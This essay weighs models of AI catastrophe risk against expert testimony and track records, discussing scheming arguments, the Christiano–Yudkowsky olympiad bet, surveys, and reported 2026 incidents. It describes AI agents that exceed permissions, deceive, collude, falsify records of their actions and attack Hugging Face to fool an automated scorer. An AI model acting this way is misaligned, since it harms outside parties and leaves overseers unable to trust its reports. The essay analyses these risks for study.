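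The behaviour of present systems is a poor test of the prediction about corrigibility. Soares pointed out that a weak system might accept a correction because it is corrigible, because it is pursuing good ends, or because it has some other goal and predicts that accepting will serve that goal better than risking a shutdown.

A single proposed method that worked would disprove the last step, that no proposed method works. But people might not know that a method worked until they had relied on it with a dangerous system. For most readers, this step also rests on testimony that Yudkowsky and others have searched for a solution and not found one.

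### Whether counting goals constrains anything

Some people argue that an AI system that behaves well in training is probably a schemer, meaning that it behaves well only to protect a long-term aim its developers didn't intend. Their reason is that, of all the goals the system could have, very few match what the developers intended and an enormous number don't.

This conclusion needs more than a count. Suppose there are 100 possible goals, of which one is the intended goal and each of the others would lead to scheming. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of the intended goal is 1%. If training is 1,000 times as likely to produce the intended goal as any particular alternative, the chance is

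1,000 / (1,000 + 99) ≈ 91%

The count of goals is the same in both cases. It also depends on how someone divides them up. Making paperclips and making staples could be two goals, or one goal of making office supplies, and the argument gives no rule for deciding which.

The same reasoning gives wrong predictions where people can check it. Suppose a network must learn a yes-or-no rule for 1,024 possible inputs and trains on 1,000 of them. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to answer the other 24. All of them fit the training data, but only one is correct on every input. If training chose among them at random, the network would get about half of the new inputs right. When the rule is simple, networks often do far better than that, so training must strongly favour some answers over others.

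A defender of the argument can reply that training favours simple patterns, and that a schemer's goal may be simpler than a full account of what people want. This argument is better, but it depends on a claim about what training favours. Researchers can begin to test such claims, as they did when they predicted how small networks would track hidden factors. Shah thought it possible that what people want is "natural" enough for a system to learn from safe examples alone, which is a rival claim about what training favours.

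With equal weights, the count predicts that researchers who could read AI systems' aims would find that nearly all the systems were schemers. But the success of ordinary training is a good reason to reject equal weights, and without any weights the count makes no prediction.

### Ngo's request for advance predictions

In his 2021 dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made using expected utility theory. If the theory was as deep as Yudkowsky thought, it should have revealed something about systems that people could already check.

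Yudkowsky replied that this is rare, because people have usually already made the same prediction from common sense. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, and he thought no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, even though a sceptic would call it obvious. Expected utility theory predicts that if a regulation stops someone making money, they will look for a way around it. He thought the field had only two major data points about general optimisers, natural selection and humans, and the outcomes of both were already known. In his view, people could either reason carefully from those two or claim to be modest while relying on unstated theories.

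Ngo accepted that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour. But people easily overestimate how strongly those facts support an elegant theory, and he thought science had found roughly one reliable protection against this, which is to make predictions that could turn out false. The theory had only two data points, and it seemed to him a major omission that nobody had used it to predict anything new about either. Yudkowsky said that he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions. Without one, he lowered his confidence, as someone lost in a forest would trust a guess about which way is north less than a map.

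He later added that Ngo was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. People came to trust Newton's theory of gravity because it predicted where astronomers would find Neptune, but their trust in probability theory doesn't rest on a discovery like that. He thought Ngo should ask how we know the real thing is close to the abstraction, instead of asking for proof that the abstraction is powerful.

Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was defined well enough to yield any predictions. When Yudkowsky called something a prediction of consequentialism, Ngo felt much as he would if the investor George Soros called something a prediction of "reflexivity", Soros's theory of markets. He wanted advance predictions because they help separate "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors", just as asking for a bet separates a real forecast from a story made up afterwards.

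Yudkowsky is right that an agent with circular preferences can be drained of money by a series of trades, and this can be proved mathematically without an experiment. But the claim that training will produce systems that plan as the mathematics describes, and keep doing so as they get stronger, is empirical. By his own standard, he has to show that real AI systems are close to the abstraction, and his examples provide little evidence of that. People would want some things more than others and act on their expectations if his theory were true, but also if they were rough planners whose habits, rules and loyalties often override their plans. The likelihood ratio of these observations under the two theories is therefore close to 1, although the theories have very different implications for AI.

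One reader of the dialogue proposed a test on bacteria. A bacterium can often turn one chemical into another and back. If it uses its resources efficiently, researchers should be able to assign each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more valuable chemicals into less valuable ones. The prediction could fail if a cell broke this pattern and nobody could find a hidden benefit, which would be a serious blow to the theory. Even if the prediction succeeded, it would be much stronger evidence about what natural selection produces than about what developers' training methods produce.

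Ngo also raised Yudkowsky's own track record. Yudkowsky's early writing emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself better at improving itself. Developers instead got powerful systems by training networks with far more computation. Yudkowsky said his argument had been correct about its subject, but something else had happened first. Ngo answered that a forecast that rests on an unstated assumption that nothing else will intervene is wrong if something does. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that if he was wrong about other things, he might well be wrong in a similar way. He still believed that a sufficiently smart AI would improve itself very quickly. The signs in 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research fit this belief, but someone who expected gradual improvement would also predict them.

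### Plans and disasters made concrete

Yudkowsky thought vagueness was mainly a problem for optimists. He told Shah that hopeful plans sound good only while nobody says exactly what the AI will do. One example was "an AGI that just helps humans". Its supporter can call it extremely powerful while picturing it designing molecular factories, then call it extremely safe while picturing it giving a mathematician a hint, without having in mind a single system that is both.

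Yudkowsky uses the case of an AI building molecular factories to check whether the properties can go together, and so to find out how the parts of a plan constrain one another. He doesn't want anyone to believe that the AI will build them, so this differs from the use of detail that misleads forecasters.

Shah had noticed the same vagueness in stories about doom. He accepted the part where a misaligned superintelligence designs a deadly pathogen, but the stories didn't clearly explain how developers built the superintelligence or why its aims were bad enough to cause extinction. He also offered concrete uses for AI in alignment research. An assistant could label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make another system misbehave.

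Yudkowsky answered that a better view of a system's insides would give people stronger evidence that it was planning to kill them, but no way to make it stop. Shah pointed out that developers could train a system on the bad inputs that an assistant found. Stating the plans concretely showed that the two men had imagined much the same kind of help and disagreed about how hard the remaining problem was, but it didn't refute the plans.

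When Shah asked for a concrete disaster, Yudkowsky imagined a scaled-up relative of MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play games. Developers train it on video games, text, puzzles and robot tasks. It learns that people affect some of its problems and starts manipulating those people to earn more reward. The developers recognise the warning sign but can only hide the symptoms, while AGI becomes easier for others to build. Shah found this believable eventually, though perhaps not as soon as Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky called it only a "vaguely plausible rough scenario" and gave it no date or probability. But people can check its order of events, in which visible manipulation for reward comes before any catastrophe.

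### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wanted a prediction that could be tested sooner. He expects AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes and most other technologies, improving more predictably as the industry grows. Yudkowsky expects AI to pass a threshold and then improve extremely fast.

In a conversation with Cotra, Christiano and Yudkowsky couldn't agree on what past progress in AI showed. Christiano estimated that the Go program AlphaZero was about 3,200 rating points stronger than a program from 2012. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so AlphaZero represented 16 years of progress in about five. Allowing for better hardware and unreliable ratings, he guessed that it was ten years ahead of schedule. He didn't think this made a sudden jump likely in a more important technology, because very few people had been working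 on Go. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked a measure after the fact to make progress look smooth, and Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014. Since both could fit AlphaZero into their views, Christiano asked for a prediction about how AI would look different before the end of the world.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for school pupils. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would be able to win a gold medal. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

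They kept score in bits. A forecaster earns one bit for giving the actual outcome twice the probability that a rival gave it. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

and if none did, Christiano would earn

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

or about an eighth of a bit. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes, so Yudkowsky earned his bit. He had also given the result about seven times the probability that the median superforecaster gave a similar question in the 2022 tournament.

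Someone who had trusted the two men equally could now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. Christiano originally suggested this, but he moved the suggestion to a footnote after a reader called it far too strong. Neither man had thought about the question for more than a few hours. One bit is also a small amount of evidence. Even if 16% was exactly the right probability, a bet like this would earn Yudkowsky on average only

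0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

and he would need about 130 of them to build up a likelihood ratio of 100.

The bet was weak evidence about their theories for another reason. Christiano wrote beforehand that it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It couldn't test trend extrapolation because there was almost no trend. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a jump there wouldn't contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. And the two men were optimistic about similar methods, so the bet couldn't reveal much about the nature of intelligence.

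He said that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. He planned a smaller change if AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems. That is what happened in 2025, when neither company's model solved the sixth problem. He had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years, and Yudkowsky had given no number for it.

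Luck with the problems mattered too. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or less, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, a rating only two earlier problems had received. The models solved the five easier problems, but two Google systems had already solved harder ones, rated 40 in 2024 and 30 in May 2025. Epoch thought the models' real achievement was reliability, since each had only one attempt at each proof and left no logical gaps in the five.

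Yudkowsky still gets his bit, because he made his forecast years before AI could solve such problems. But if earlier systems could nearly do the same work, the medal looks less like a sudden jump and more like one step in a gradual improvement, as Christiano would expect, even though the improvement came sooner than he thought likely.

Other bets would have tested their theories better. Yudkowsky had suggested that a doubling of the world economy within four years, before the world ends, was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the world was about to end. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time.

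### What the 2026 incidents are evidence for

By 2026 there was more direct evidence about what AI agents do when their instructions hinder them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agents both exceeded their permissions and used deception. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

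The most serious incident came in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents recognised that this was outside their task but joined in anyway.

People could explain the incident by saying that the agents wanted power, that they were gaming the score, or that the test was badly set up. Each explanation is easy to fit to the incident afterwards. To compare them fairly, we should look at what their supporters had published before the incident and ask what each explanation would have led people to expect.

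According to the 2021 argument, most goals give a capable system reasons to seek power, which makes break-ins more likely in general. But we can't infer from it whether a system would attack early and noisily or wait quietly until it could win, so what happened was not particularly likely under the argument. Yudkowsky's scenario for Shah was closer to what happened. In it, a system starts to treat whatever determines its reward as part of the problem it has to solve, long before it could take over. However, that system manipulates people, and Yudkowsky offered the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast.

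The closest match was a finding in METR's June progress report (2026). Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the tasks or appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no cases in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. Someone extrapolating from this pattern would have expected the next big incident to involve an agent trying to pass a task.

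METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They had already found a way to get the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject an answer if it detected how they had got it, so they looked for ways to fool it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that some agents had other reasons for joining, such as getting shared computing resources or login details. They only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

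Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone who expected agents to game scores would have given this kind of motive an 80% chance, and someone who expected them to pursue long-term power would have given it 30%. The likelihood ratio would be about 2.7 in favour of score-gaming. Applying that ratio once for each of the 700 attackers would be a mistake. The agents were talking to one another, and most ran on the same internal model, so they are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

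The faulty-test explanation predicted less of the agents' behaviour. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. This helps explain when the trouble began, and poor isolation helps explain how it could spread. But an agent with an impossible task could also have reported that it was impossible, and a fault in the test doesn't predict whether an agent will report the problem or cheat without a further claim about the agent's aims. Developers could separate the two causes by giving similar agents solvable tasks and checking how much of the cheating remains.

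The score-gaming explanation also failed to predict much of what happened. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, who also worked on the investigation, lists five things she had got wrong beforehand. She had expected the agents to be after the answers, and hadn't expected so many agents, so much communication or such efforts to falsify records of their own actions. She was also surprised that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. An agent that only wanted a high score for itself should have let others take those risks, so the simplest version of the explanation failed. Perhaps training had rewarded agents for the success of a group, or perhaps they had come to value helping other agents for its own sake. The failure is useful because these possibilities lead to different predictions about agents trained alone.

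The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. The investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may omit their real motives. There was so much of this reasoning that the investigators had to use AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable for much of the analysis. The investigators also looked almost entirely at one week in July, although agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May.

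The finding that the agents didn't want power for its own sake is only partly reassuring, because the consequentialist argument doesn't depend on such a desire. According to that argument, a system with almost any goal will look for ways around obstacles, and these agents broke into another company to find out how a test was marked. The break-in supports the claim about planning over the view that AI systems will stay within their permissions even when that means failing. It provides little support for the claim that training produces lasting goals that conflict with human survival.

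Cotra draws the more alarming conclusion that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating people knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. At the end of August she predicted that within six months, leading AI agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Unlike most claims about AI risk, this prediction has a date. But people could argue indefinitely about what agents are capable of unless someone describes a test in advance that would settle it.

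Investigators could also test why agents game scores. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether a developer's planned fix would remove the cause. If rewards for passing tests taught the agents to cheat, investigators should be able to find training runs in which cheating earned reward, and agents trained without those runs should cheat less. If they cheated just as much, the cheating would need another explanation.

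## Weighing a model against testimony and the record

Until investigators run tests like these, anyone with a model of AI risk will keep meeting well-informed people who reject its conclusion, and will face Valentine's question of how to keep that conclusion only when the people who disagree are wrong.

It helps to separate two claims about the box of gears. The first is that if the observer's model is correct, Joe is wrong. *Gears in Understanding* calls this logic "immune to social pressure". The second is that the model is correct. A thousand reports like Joe's could be overwhelming evidence against this second claim.

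### Three contrary reports

Suppose the observer is 95% confident in the model, which is odds of 19 to 1. Three people look into the box separately, and each reports that the last gear turns the other way. Suppose each would say this 80% of the time if the model is wrong and 20% of the time if it is right, a likelihood ratio of 4 against the model. The odds become

19 / (4 × 4 × 4) = 19/64

and the observer's credence falls to about 23%. If only the first person looked and the other two repeated what they heard, there is really one report. The odds are then 19/4, and the credence falls only to 83%.

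Usually the observer doesn't know which of these happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the second and third people copied the first. The chance of hearing three contrary reports is then

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.54 if the model is wrong, and

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.027 if it is right.

The likelihood ratio is about 20 instead of 64, which leaves a credence of 49%. Even a small chance of copying can explain away much of the agreement, because three independent people would rarely all make the same mistake. If the chance of copying is 50%, the credence is 75%.

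The observer can also go back to the box, nudge the first gear, and watch each of the others in turn. Suppose the three reports were independent, so the credence before this check is 23%. If a correct model always passes and a wrong one passes one time in 50, a pass raises the credence to 94%. Valentine argues that evidence about the model itself has more leverage than evidence about what other people think, which is true when the check is this good. Passing a check with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the credence only to 31%, and the observer should still mostly believe the reports. So a person can reasonably disagree with a crowd to the extent that they have good ways of checking their model and have used them.

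Talking to Joe may help too. Valentine suggests that Joe may believe something specific, such as that one gear sits on a track. He may also have only counted the gears and miscounted, or he may be lying. If Joe mentions a track, the observer can look for it. Similarly, a sceptic about AI risk who says that training makes systems reliably willing to accept correction has given the other side something to investigate. People who give only a probability haven't done so, whether they are sceptics who say 0.1% or worried people who say 50%.

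### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them.

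The median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, because some people gave much higher answers. Across three versions of the question, 26% of researchers put the chance at 25% or more.

*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives the same median and roughly the same mean. A reader who sees both articles still has evidence from only one survey, just as the observer had only one report when two people copied the first.

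It would also be a mistake to treat the researchers as independent witnesses. The three versions of the question received 1,489 answers. If each answer favoured the danger being real by a likelihood ratio of just 1.01, and all were independent, the combined ratio would be

1.01¹⁴⁸⁹ ≈ 2.7 million

A larger survey gives a more accurate picture of what researchers think, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. The size of a survey is therefore not a good reason to become almost certain of a catastrophe.

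The question also covers risks outside the model of unintended aims. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe, people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. A researcher could answer 10% because of engineered viruses without endorsing a theory about what training does to a system's aims. When the survey asked about particular scenarios for the next 30 years, 46% of researchers thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for AI making false information easier to spread.

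Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their paper on the 2023 survey, that the respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting it. The respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, and 27 years to solve long-standing unsolved problems. About three years later, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people were already using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This is a reason to distrust the respondents' dates, but it is little evidence about the accuracy of their estimates of danger.

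### How the wording changes the answers

The 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The survey asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In the latest survey they were still 56 years apart, at 2042 and 2098.

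Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and these may have made people think of obstacles.

Researchers' forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Some named the year by which they would give machines a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed dates, which implied a wait of 34 years.

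If researchers were using gears-level models, their date for all tasks would largely determine their date for all occupations. The two 2023 dates are 69 years apart, so many researchers were probably giving impressions instead. People who run surveys can have trouble with wording too. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, thanked the institute for revising its report after an error about how one question was framed.

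Answers about extinction depend less on the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the 2023 survey used four versions of the question, each with a median answer of 5% or 10%. Researchers who said they had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that a few very worried people didn't produce the result, but it also means the typical answer can't owe much to careful study of the arguments. The *FAQ* also acknowledges a worry that people who seldom use probabilities may say 5% when they mean something far smaller.

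A median can also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Experts who share their arguments

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

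Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

These are serious people, and some of them have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. But they spoke within days of one another, and Hubinger was responding to Coxon. Hinton said that an estimate was reasonable, which is weaker evidence than reaching the same number independently. Company staff have watched AI systems behave far more than most people have, but nobody has yet read the aims of a large network from its internals, so the staff have only black-box evidence about those aims.

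Their figures also can't be meaningfully averaged, because they are estimates of different things. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. It also cites a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which applies only if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't coordinate a slowdown.

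Irving's figure comes from a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania, the makers found people through their own contacts, mainly people with something to say agreed to take part, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The makers admit that the sample isn't representative.

It is hard to tell how many experts rely on the same few arguments, and a survey can itself spread an argument. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave some researchers an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, and asked how likely that argument was to be about right. Researchers who answered "likely" were judging the argument they had been given and did not add a new one.

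Experts' agreement can be strong evidence even when they all rely on the same argument. If ten mathematicians search a proof for errors and find none, their agreement counts for a lot because each could have found a mistake. It would be much weaker evidence if nine of them had trusted the first. So it matters more whether experts checked an argument separately than whether they thought of it separately. Their agreement is evidence that the argument has no obvious flaw, but someone who already believes the argument would be counting it twice if they treated that agreement as a second reason to accept the conclusion.

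The same applies to sceptics. Many of those in the 2023 study of disagreement began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. If that assumption is wrong about AI, they all share the error.

### Combining a model with everything else

A short way to write the earlier calculation, which allowed for a model being wrong, is

*P* = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

where *c* is the credence in the model, *m* is the probability the model gives and *b* is the probability if the model is wrong. Suppose a model of AI training implies an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a person would put the chance at 2% if the model is wrong. With a credence of 30% in the model, the answer is

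0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.02 ≈ 25%

and with a credence of 5% it is about 6%. Even the second person, who thinks the model is almost certainly wrong, gets two-thirds of their estimate from it. Changing *b* makes less difference. For the person with a credence of 30%, raising *b* from 2% to 4% adds only 1.4 percentage points to the answer.

The formula gives the wrong answer if *b* already allows for the model being true. People can easily make this mistake by taking *b* from a survey. Suppose an expert's overall estimate is 10%, and the expert has a credence of 10% in the model. The expert's own *b* is then

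(0.10 − 0.1 × 0.8) / 0.9 ≈ 2.2%

Someone who gives the model 30% credence and uses this expert's 10% as *b* will get 31%. The correct value of *b* is 2.2%, which gives 26%. A base rate can cause the same problem, because it is usually an estimate made without knowing whether the model is true, while *b* should assume the model is false.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has real estimates for separate cases. In May and June 2026, its panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, a person who gave rapid progress a 25% chance could combine them:

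0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

But someone with a model of how AI systems acquire bad aims shouldn't use the 2% as *b*. Slow progress doesn't make that model false, and the experts may have allowed for it when they gave their answers.

The formula also treats a model as either right or wrong. Training might leave AI systems with unintended aims that developers can find and correct, in which case neither *m* nor *b* fits. The forecaster can add a third case, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1.

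### Sequence and cluster thinking

Some people distrust any calculation in which one speculative number can dominate the answer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguishes sequence thinking from cluster thinking. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a question into parts, makes a best guess about each and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the question from several viewpoints, gives more weight to the more robust ones and limits how much any one can influence the decision.

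Suppose a government could spend £1 billion on a safety measure, and an untested argument implies a 1% chance that it will prevent £10 trillion of damage. The expected benefit is £100 billion, so someone using sequence thinking would pay. Someone using cluster thinking would also ask how similar measures have done, what critics say and whether the people making the argument have been right before. If most of these viewpoints count against the measure, the large expected benefit won't outweigh them. This caution would be justified if the true chance were 0.001%, since the expected benefit would then be only £100 million.

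Sequence thinking makes it easy for others to see which number to dispute. Cluster thinking offers some protection against whatever the calculation leaves out, but people usually choose its weights by intuition. Its viewpoints may also share a source. If the base rate, the superforecasters' predictions and common sense all rest on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, they are close to one viewpoint. Cluster thinking therefore works badly for unprecedented events, because most familiar viewpoints will count against them whether or not they are going to happen.

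Wentworth considers averaging models a black-box method, even when every model in the average has gears. In his view, the classification depends on how a model divides the system at the top level, and an average doesn't divide it at all. For example, if the formula gives 25% and no catastrophe happens, the forecaster won't know which of the three inputs was wrong, or whether any was. The forecaster also can't tell from the 25% whether the risk would fall if developers stopped rewarding systems for high scores, though the model implies that it would.

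Averaging is still often a good way to forecast, as the 2022 tournament showed. But people who have to decide what to do should keep the separate models as well as the average.

### When each kind of evidence should count for more

The cases so far suggest five things to ask before deciding how much weight to give a mechanism, the record and other people's opinions:

- How new is the situation? The record is a good guide to another tram line, but a worse one to an AI system that developers train differently.
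- How many past cases are there? Twenty finished projects can outweigh a detailed plan, but two or three loose analogies can't outweigh much.
- How soon do people find out that they were wrong? Frequent feedback exposes bad models, and also shows whose judgement to trust. In the trial of heart drugs, a count of deaths was enough to overrule a mechanism that doctors had believed.
- Has anyone checked the parts of the model separately? A person whose model has passed hard tests at every step can hold out against many contrary reports. Someone whose model only sounds convincing should give way to a few good independent ones.
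- Is the purpose to forecast or to intervene? A trend may be enough to predict next year's systems. To choose between two ways of training them, developers need to know what each would change.

Advanced AI has no close precedent, and the feedback that matters most would come too late. Both facts favour a gears-level model, as does the aim of preventing a catastrophe rather than just predicting one. But nobody has tested the most important parts of the available models, which is a reason not to trust them very much.

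### A judgement about the original claim

The original claim was based on a rough model in which training keeps any aims that produce good scores, and a much more capable system will act on the unintended ones when it gets new options. The numbers below are rough judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

A fair starting point is a 25% credence, or odds of 1 to 3, that this model describes much more capable systems. Training clearly selects for high scores, but researchers haven't shown what aims it produces in a large network. The July attack on Hugging Face is perhaps twice as likely if the model is right as if it is wrong, which changes the odds to 2 to 3, or 40%.

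Most superforecasters think the risk is very low. The starting credence already allows for their general doubts about long arguments. Because they share many assumptions, the rest of their disagreement can count as one report with a likelihood ratio of 2 against the model, which returns the odds to 1 to 3. The worried researchers rely largely on the model and incidents already counted, so their opinions add little new evidence.

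Suppose the model is right. A catastrophe still requires systems powerful enough to cause one and people who fail to stop them, and earlier misbehaviour may give people a warning. A reasonable figure for *m* is 40%. If the model is wrong, AI could still cause a catastrophe in other ways, such as through misuse or a mechanism nobody has thought of, so *b* can be 2%. The result is

0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.02 ≈ 12%

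A credence of 10% in the model and an *m* of 20% would give about 4%, while a credence of 40% and an *m* of 80% would give about 33%. The 12% figure is close to the median in the latest survey of AI researchers, but this doesn't confirm it, because anyone choosing the inputs now probably knows the survey result.

Another survey of people who have heard the same arguments would hardly change this estimate, but a direct test of the model could change it a lot. Suppose researchers developed a method for telling whether a network aims at its score or at what its developers intended, and the method was right five times in six. If it indicated that a large network aimed at its score, credence in the model would rise from 25% to about 63%, and the estimate of catastrophe from 12% to 26%. If it indicated the intended aim, the estimate of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. These figures assume that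 the result would also hold for much more capable systems. Researchers who doubted that should move less far from 12% in either direction.
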